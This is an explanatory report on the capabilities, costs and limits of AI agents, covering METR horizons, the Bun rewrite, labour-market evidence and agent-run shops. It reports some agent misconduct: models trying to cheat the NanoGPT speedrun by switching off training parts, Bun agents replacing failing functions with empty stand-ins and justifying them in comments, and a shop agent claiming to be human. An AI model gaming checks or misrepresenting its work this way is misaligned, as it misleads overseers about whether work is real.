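METR's test tasks are tidier than most real work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, the agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Witkin also objects that METR's human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group of its peers. If those people were unusually slow, METR's time horizons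 are all too long, though their growth rate would be less affected than their length.

Another problem is that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as jobs get longer, according to the Center for AI Safety. In METR's formula, β is then zero or below, so the curve has no 50% horizon. Fable 5 passes about 16% of projects overall, and its success rate does not reach 50% even on the shortest ones. The evidence is thin, because Fable 5's 38 successes leave only a few at each length. The Center for AI Safety also accepts that length does predict difficulty in coding.

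Mythos Preview probably completes about half of the self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled newcomer 16 hours and whose answers a program can check. The claim that "an AI can do a 16-hour job" is therefore too broad. The result is remarkable for software, but the shop owner can't infer from it whether an agent can produce a catalogue.

### How errors add up

Suppose the catalogue takes ten steps, each depending on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 80% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody fixes them, the chance of a correct catalogue is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To get the whole catalogue right 90% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right almost 99% of the time.

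Catching errors raises the success rate a great deal. If a check after each step finds every error, and the agent gets one more attempt with the same 80% chance, success per step rises to 96% and success on the whole job to 66%. If the check finds only half the errors, those rates are 88% and 28%. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to its scaffold helped because an agent that cannot detect its own mistakes gains little from a second attempt.

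Some mistakes can't be repaired. An agent can redo a page layout, but it can't easily take back an order for 5,000 printed copies with the wrong price. Few of METR's tasks allow mistakes like this, so its success rates are probably too high for agents that spend money or write to customers.

METR's results also show that the ten-step example is too simple. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would then be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 because the model failed some short tasks and completed some very long ones.

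### METR's experiments on real projects

METR has also tested AI on software projects that people were working on anyway. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later round, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original group and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include no effect (METR, 2026). METR thinks late-2025 AI probably did speed developers up, and by more than these figures suggest, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were often missing from the experiment. For example, a developer who no longer wants to do certain work without AI won't submit it to a study that might forbid AI.

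A newer METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", has no pass mark. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

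According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a further 1% gain takes people about 16 hours of work, which costs $2,500. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. These results come from a single task that was already heavily optimised, and METR calls the human cost very uncertain. Still, they fit a pattern METR has seen elsewhere, in which agents do well on small budgets and fall behind people as the work gets harder.

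### Naam's case that real horizons are much shorter

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. His evidence comes from the AI companies. OpenAI published monthly success rates for agents on its researchers' own tasks, grouped by task length, in September and published an update in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model.

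Naam uses these data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. He compares these horizons with estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using the rule of thumb that five extra points double the 80% horizon. The estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times too long. He finds that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

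Naam acknowledges that part of this gap is expected. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the relevant field can be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Agents would close that gap within about a year if internal horizons doubled every few months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

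OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Drawing a curve like METR's through these points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates because each curve has only two points, and rounding alone could shift the 80% figures by several minutes. But they suggest that Naam and the forecasters could both be partly right, because agents became much more likely to finish a long task while the length of task they could finish dependably hardly changed.

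The kind of task may explain why. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. If enough of the tasks are of kinds that agents usually fail, the average success rate can't reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But OpenAI reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct, so some successes may be worth less than they seem.

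### What METR found at Anthropic

An agent can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used internal data and about 15 interviews to examine how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

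METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. He also thinks that Anthropic gained speed partly by catching up with its rivals.

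These findings are compatible with Naam's short horizons, because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own. An agent that fails half of its half-day tasks can still save time if a researcher can quickly tell which ones failed, although the need for human review limits how much. The findings also do not refute Naam's complaint that benchmarks are a poor guide to messy work, because the 1.9 figure measures progress on benchmarks. METR lists the index's reliance on easily checked tasks as a reason that it may have overestimated the acceleration.

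Staff estimates are much higher. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

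Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

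There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also criticised Anthropic's public risk report of August for understating the acceleration. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found.

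Anthropic's R&D Automation Index goes further than METR's report by tracking how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

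The index is weaker evidence than METR's report. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and an AI judge of freelance work had overrated new models by a factor of two or more. A steep rise over six months is also a poor basis for a forecast, because the remaining research may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

### Evidence from labour markets

If agents could already replace many remote workers, demand for those workers should be falling. In France, it is growing more slowly than in the rest of the job market. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory, which compared vacancies before and after ChatGPT's launch. By the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in French vacancies within the same sector. The slowdown in France affected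 experienced workers as well as beginners. The equivalent figures were 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden.

Coface does not claim to have shown that AI caused the slowdown. Agents are unlikely to explain its start, which appeared in the third quarter of 2023, because even two years later the best agent could complete only 2.5% of freelance projects. Employers may have needed fewer people because chatbots helped the remaining staff, or held back on hiring because they expected better AI, or cut jobs for other reasons.

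Freelance platforms give a closer view of the work that agents might take over. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Profiles, education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This suggests that clients increasingly treat freelancers in these fields as interchangeable and choose on price. But Siddiq and Zhang could not see job postings or proposals, so they don't know whom clients turned down.

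Upwork (2026) reports that work involving AI is growing, but that pay is not rising for all of it. In generative AI and creative production, the number of new contracts rose 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell 13%. In professional services that combine AI with expertise in an established field, volume rose 72% and earnings 22%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from the idea that people and AI work best together. AI-related projects may also have larger budgets only because clients bring AI into projects that were already big.

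Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, that a few of its clients' agents had begun posting job ads on the site for tasks the agents could not complete themselves. She said they were not having much success so far.

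## How fast, how cheaply and in what numbers can agents work?

Agents have finished a few software projects in days when people would have needed months, and Anthropic reports running more than 1,000 agents on one project. Agents are not yet clearly cheaper than people for freelance work, because a client also pays for failed attempts and for checking the results. Each added agent helps less, since some work can't be split and much work still needs a person's approval.

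### How agents rewrote Bun in 11 days

The most detailed account of agents working at speed is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). It describes how agents translated Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner reports that the agents took 11 days, from 4 to 14 May 2026, and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. He created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product.

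The work had five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. The model turned the discussion into a written guide, and agents added a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory.
2. He tested the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents translated the rest, with 64 of them running at once in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote the code, two looked for bugs and one applied the fixes.
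4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, because none of the new code ran at first.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

The agents wrote the code, but Sumner, an engineer who knew the project extremely well, monitored them on most of the 11 days. He read their output, looked for problems and had the model change the process when he found one.

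Writing the code took less time than getting it to pass the tests. At their peak, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate the roughly one million new lines would take 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Getting the tests to pass on every type of computer took from 8 to 14 May, more than half of the project.

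Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. The programmer Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than the latest official release, which supports the claim. Compared with the year Sumner estimated the team would need, 11 days is about 33 times faster. The 44 days from the first code to the June release is about eight times faster, which is the fairer figure if the team's year would have included the same preparation.

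This job also suited agents unusually well, because the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and Bun's tests, with a million separate checks, worked on both versions. The shop owner's catalogue, by contrast, has no earlier version to copy, and no program can check whether it looks good.

### Other fast projects

Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system in eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. One of the company's engineers asked the model to design the system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs), which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. The resulting system reportedly boots on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer.

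Hindustan Times gives no start date, cost or figure for the engineer's hours, and it cites no outside test. A system that boots may also be far from reliable enough for everyday use. The example is decent evidence that a very large team of agents can work towards one result for a week, but it doesn't show how much faster they were than people.

The cost and level of supervision are clearer for an earlier Anthropic project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes assigning 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without active human intervention and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working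 together created a new C compiler* (2026), which warns that the result has important caveats.

Some mathematical work is just as easy to check. Anthropic had tested Fable 5.2 on writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. A team of 1,000 agents then completed the proof in 30 hours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The mathematics was already known, so the agents did not have to discover the proof themselves.

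Customers have made similar claims. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Stripe's claim that Fable 5 updated a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, a job the payments company says would have taken a full team over two months. The two-month figure is an estimate, since no team did the job, and companies have little reason to publicise projects where agents saved no time.

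A single agent can be slow. In measurements by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes per task and took more than four minutes to begin its answer (cited in O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). O'Shei concludes that the model is better suited to work that can run overnight, such as checking software or searching legal documents, than to work where a person is waiting. Anthropic sells a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which would cut a 45-minute task to 18 minutes at best.

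### What does an accepted job cost?

The price of one attempt is a poor guide to what a client pays, because many attempts fail. If *a* is the agent's cost per attempt, *k* is the cost of checking the result and *p* is the success rate, then:

cost per accepted job = (*a* + *k*) / *p*

At a 50% success rate, for example, a client pays on average for two attempts and two checks to get one usable result. The formula works best for a large batch of different jobs. It underestimates the cost of repeated attempts at the same job, because an agent that fails to transcribe a piece of music once will probably fail again.

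The Remote Labor Index, which compares agents' work with that of paid freelancers, provides data for estimating this cost. The estimates in the table are the spending limit for each project divided by the success rate, and they exclude the cost of checking the work.

| Agent | Limit per project | Success rate | Cost per accepted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | $30 | 2.5% | $1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.25% | $800 |
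| Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.33% | $600 |
| Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $949 |
| Fable 5.2 | $150 (assumed) | 41.3% | $363 |

These figures are upper bounds, because the Center for AI Safety chose the July limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. The figure for Fable 5.2 is hypothetical. Anthropic gives no budget with its self-reported 41.3%, so the table assumes the same limit as for Fable 5.

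The freelancers charged $633 per project on average, but the median price was $200. At the full limit, Fable 5 would cost more than the average price even before anyone checks its work, and Fable 5.2 would cost between the median and the average. An agent could therefore save money on a $2,000 animation but cost more than a freelancer on a $100 logo, unless it completed the logo for much less than its limit.

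A client can also try the agent first and hire a freelancer only if it fails. The expected cost is then *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*H*, where *H* is the freelancer's price. If *H* is $633 and checking costs nothing, trying Fable 5 first raises the average bill to $683, while trying Fable 5.2 first lowers it to $522, a saving of about 18%. This assumes that the agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive jobs, which is roughly consistent with the Center for AI Safety's finding that success did not fall as jobs got longer, though longer jobs are not always more expensive.

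The cost of checking can easily use up that saving. At a 15.8% success rate, every dollar spent checking each attempt adds $6.33 to the cost of an accepted job, and at 41.3% it adds $2.42. In the Fable 5.2 example, the client could spend up to $111 checking each attempt before hiring a freelancer became cheaper. That would pay for about five hours at the freelancers' average rate of $22, but much less of a senior designer's time. Clients have to check freelancers' work too, so only the extra checking counts against the agent. The client also needs to catch failures, because a wrong price in 5,000 printed catalogues could cost more than the whole job.

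The agent's share of the cost may fall quickly. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI ran Fable 5.2, but not its own model, at maximum effort, and that the two scores covered different numbers of tasks. Mowshowitz objects in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the maximum setting makes Fable 5.2 look needlessly expensive. One setting lower, Fable 5.2 ties with OpenAI's model at 62 points on Artificial Analysis' index, only three points below its score at maximum effort.

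OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same test at less than a third of the cost. The two models launched less than three months apart. If an attempt cost $7.50 instead of $150 and succeeded 20.8% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra did on the Remote Labor Index, the agent would cost $36 per accepted job. Spending an hour checking each attempt, at $22 an hour, would add $106 per accepted job. At these prices, a client would save more by making the work easier to check than by finding a cheaper model.

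### When extra spending stops helping

Spending more on an agent doesn't always produce more progress on a hard problem. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the best agent had an expenditure horizon of only $3,300, which is the budget above which people become better value.

METR estimated the cost of human work in two ways: it interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors, and it had an AI model estimate the work behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about $2,500 for a 1% gain, at $150 an hour. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would increase speed by about 4%, whereas the best agent gained about 1.5% with the same maximum budget.

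Most of the agents' ideas were adjustments to settings. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas could be used in principle, but found many unoriginal. The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so someone had to check whether each gain was real. METR estimates all the human work on the contest at about $250,000, roughly 75 times the best agent's expenditure horizon.

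These results probably understate what current agents can do, because METR did not test Fable 5 or any later model. They also don't cover the usual arrangement, in which a person decides what to try and an agent does part of the work. METR expects that a person and an agent could do better together than either could alone if they divided the work well, though in some of its earlier studies people did worse with AI than without it.

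### How many agents can run at once?

The number of agents that an organisation can run depends on its computing power and on how much of it each agent uses. A simple estimate, measured in tokens, is:

number of agents = total tokens produced per second / tokens per second for one agent

The second quantity is uncertain. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast used the speed of human thought, which he put at about 8.4 tokens a second. The measurements O'Shei cites suggest that a current agent can use far more. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per 45-minute task, and its output costs $40 per million tokens. If the whole cost was for output, the model produced about 246 tokens a second. The true figure must be lower, because part of the cost was for input.

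At the public price, $1 billion a year buys about 793,000 tokens of Fable 5.2 output a second. That is enough for 94,000 agents at Steinhardt's speed but only 3,200 at 246 tokens a second. If the 16 agents in the C compiler project ran without a break for two weeks, they cost about $3.70 an hour each, and at that rate $1 billion would pay for about 31,000 agents for a year. So $1 billion a year could pay for anywhere from a few thousand to nearly 100,000 agents working day and night.

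Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 changes in the same way. At 246 tokens a second, the computing power for his 1.8 million copies would support only about 62,000 agents, with a range from 14,000 to 340,000. Each would produce text 29 times as fast, but wouldn't necessarily do 29 times as much useful work, because a model can use thousands of tokens on a false start that an experienced person would avoid.

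The largest teams on record are much smaller than these limits. Besides Anthropic's two projects with about 1,000 agents, METR counted about 1,200 in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Cost may be one reason, since 1,000 agents working for eight days at $3.70 to $35 an hour each would cost $0.7 million to $6.8 million. The operating system may have cost much less, because Anthropic doesn't pay the public price for its own models and subagents can sit idle or run on cheaper models. An ordinary customer would still need a very valuable project to justify a team of that size.

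### Why 1,000 agents don't work 1,000 times as fast

Some parts of a job have to wait for others. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the greatest speed-up that extra workers can provide:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

Here *f* is the share of the job that can be split among workers and *N* is the number of workers. If 95% can be split, 1,000 agents finish the job 19.6 times as fast as one agent. The remaining 5% takes the same time however many agents there are, so even an unlimited number could not finish the job more than 20 times as fast.

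| Agents | 50% can be split | 95% can be split | 99% can be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.9 times | 9.1 times | 13.9 times |
| 64 | 2.0 times | 15.4 times | 39.3 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 19.6 times | 91.0 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 20 times | 100 times |

If 95% of a job can be split among agents, going from 64 agents to 1,000 uses almost 16 times as many workers but speeds up the job by only about a quarter. This is less wasteful than hiring 1,000 people, because idle agents produce no tokens and so cost little.

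Writing the first version of a program can be a small part of the total work. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, by msuiche, describes a project to build the core of a Windows-like operating system. After the 38 minutes, getting real Windows programs and drivers to run on that core took another eight days of work, much of it debugging, so even an instant first stage would have shortened the project by only 38 minutes. A different model did the later work, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

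Agents can also get in one another's way, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, one agent set aside the unsaved changes in the shared folder, another brought them back and a third erased changes. Sumner couldn't give each agent its own copy of the code, because the machine would have run out of disk space and the pieces had to fit together in the end. He used four copies, with 16 agents working in each, and banned the commands that had caused the problem. Even then, a single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and some tests crashed the machine.

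### Can people review the work fast enough?

If people must approve what agents produce, the number of reviewers limits the number of useful agents. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish a task every 45 minutes, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each task. The operator would then need about 333 people checking at all times. Making the agents three times as fast would raise that to 1,000 people, or one reviewer per agent.

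Demirer, Musolff and Yang found signs of such a bottleneck in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold increase in coding speed would produce a 1.3-fold increase in releases if coding made up about 36% of the work. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. Part of the gap may instead come from developers using AI to write code they never meant to release.

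The Bun project avoided this limit by replacing most human review with Bun's tests and with agents that reviewed one another's code. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to read a million new lines carefully. When Sumner found a recurring fault, he changed the process that had produced it rather than correcting each case by hand. Other software teams can copy this approach only if their tests are as thorough. It is even harder to apply in design or consulting, where automated judges have overrated the newest agents and success depends partly on the client's opinion.

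### Why copies share mistakes

Using agents to review other agents helps less when they all run on the same model. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 24% of errors. If reviewers' misses were independent, about 6% of errors would get past two reviewers, and almost none would get past ten. But some errors come from something the model doesn't know or consistently misreads, and every copy will miss those.

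If *c* is the share of errors that every copy misses, and each reviewer has a chance *m* of missing any other error, then *n* reviewers together miss a share *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ of the errors. With *c* at 5% and *m* at 20%, one reviewer misses 24%, two miss 8.8%, and ten still miss 5%. Agreement among the ten is weak evidence that the work is right. If ten copies misread the shop owner's brief in the same way, they would produce the same wrong catalogue.

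Giving the reviewer different information can reduce the problem. Sumner's reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors that the compiler had accepted. Withholding the first agent's reasoning helps with mistakes that come from its assumptions, but not with mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A reviewer built on another company's model might catch more of those.

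The Bun agents also made a shared mistake that their reviewers did not stop. Sumner had asked them to get all the code to compile, and they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. A person had to notice the problem, but it stopped across the whole team within a few hours after Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

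## What does internet access add to what an agent can do?

Internet access lets an agent find facts its model never learned, send messages to strangers, and pay for software, services and human help. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, connected agents hired staff, obtained permits and raised money for charity. They also ordered far too many supplies, invented partnerships and often lost money, because internet access lets an agent do more without improving its judgement. It also exposes the agent to instructions written by outsiders.

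### Six levels of access

Suppose a consultant wants an agent to write a report on the market for electric cargo bikes and sell it to bicycle shops. How much of the job the agent can do depends on what access the consultant gives it.

| Access | What the agent can do | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| None | Write from the model's training and the consultant's files | Learn anything newer |
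| Stored pages | Search a saved collection of trade articles and company accounts | See prices that changed after someone saved the pages |
| Approved sites | Read current figures from a statistics office and a few manufacturers | Follow a lead to any other site |
| Open reading | Search the public web for rival reports and possible buyers | Contact the buyers or read paid sources |
| Open reading and writing | Email manufacturers, publish a sample chapter, post on forums | Use services that require an account or money |
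| Accounts with payment | Buy data, sell the report online, hire someone to visit shops | Anything that the law or a provider reserves for an identified person |

An agent's knowledge grows most as it gains open access to read the internet, but its power over other people begins when it can also write. An agent that can only read may produce a bad report. One that can write may also send misleading emails to a hundred shops, and one with a payment card may waste the consultant's money on useless data. Reading and writing are not fully separate, because every page request sends some information to the site.

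Operators often mix these levels. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the second phase, the agent could browse the web and create payment links for customers, but it had to ask a person to make purchases (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). An agent can also have a lot of power on a single site. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' belongings on the company's messaging system, and nobody had to approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of this market and honoured the trades from one.

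### The same model with and without the web

OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (2025) is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them without browsing and 1.9% with it. Internet access alone did little for the model, which was poor at deciding what to search for and when to keep looking. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to search persistently, answered 51.5%, though OpenAI had trained it on similar questions.

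Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) shows a larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. The model scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and the ability to run code. Some of that gain may come from running code. Both comparisons are about a year old, and neither test resembles a whole job. Web access would probably help more with the cargo-bike report, because an agent can't work out this year's sales figures by reasoning alone.

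Web access can also distort a test. Some of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index is available online, so its organisers block the relevant pages, but Brand and Burnham warn that other sites may hold copies. They also found that two public tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, rely on web pages that no longer open. Comparing either test with APEX-Agents, which runs offline, doesn't show what web access adds, because the tests differ in too many other ways.

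### How other people's resources extend an agent's reach

An agent can use software to do tasks it lacks the skill to do itself. The AI Village, a project that gives agents computers and open-ended goals, held a chess tournament in 2025. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. The consultant's agent could similarly use a mapping program or a paid sales database. It could also rent computing power to process a data set too large for the consultant's laptop. An agent could also use rented machines to run copies of itself, an ability that self-replication tests examine.

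An agent with internet access can act in the physical world by hiring people. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on an Anthropic model. Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose two. At a café that Andon Labs runs in Stockholm, an agent built on Google's Gemini arranged electricity and internet service, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

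The consultant's agent could likewise pay someone in each city to count the cargo bikes on display, but it would have to rely on their counts. Luna sees its shop largely through photographs. It has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes SFGate and IEEE Spectrum.

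Accounts also let an agent build a reputation, which could be worth more than any single sale. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a freelance market in which agents bid for work and received public ratings. When agents could take on many jobs at once, the best-rated ones won a disproportionate share. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (equal) to 1, was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. The simulation shows how a reputation could compound, but it had no real clients, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

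### What happened when agents ran shops

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff.

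In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, weekly losses largely disappeared. Claudius ran on newer models and had a web browser, a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. Anthropic says mandatory procedures were among the most effective changes. Claudius used to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, but now it had to look up both before answering. Web access therefore helped most when the agent had to use it. The experiment can't show how much the browser helped by itself, because Anthropic changed many things at once and customers had grown tired of haggling.

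Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses.

Other failures came from gaps in knowledge and from trusting customers too readily:

- Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
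- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.
- Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the shop's chief executive.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, had told Fortune that he didn't think humans could run the vending machine business much better than AI agents (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has a commercial interest in that view, since Andon Labs now offers its platform to other organisations. He also accepts that agents do worse as a business gets more complicated.

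The café and the shop support that second point. From mid-April to early May 2026, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of this went to setup, but the agent also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the staff to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blames the model's limited memory, because the agent has no record of an order once it drops out of the text the model can read.

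Andon Market had a budget of $100,000, and by September $60,000 was left. SFGate's reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Rent may matter more, since Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) puts it at $7,500 a month. Five months' rent would be $37,500, nearly all of the $40,000 decline if it came from the same budget. New shops often lose money, and nobody gave a human manager the same budget and premises for comparison. The founders also said they didn't expect a profit and wanted to find out where agents fail.

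It is also unclear how much the agent, Luna, manages. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself while an AI held a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but then persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

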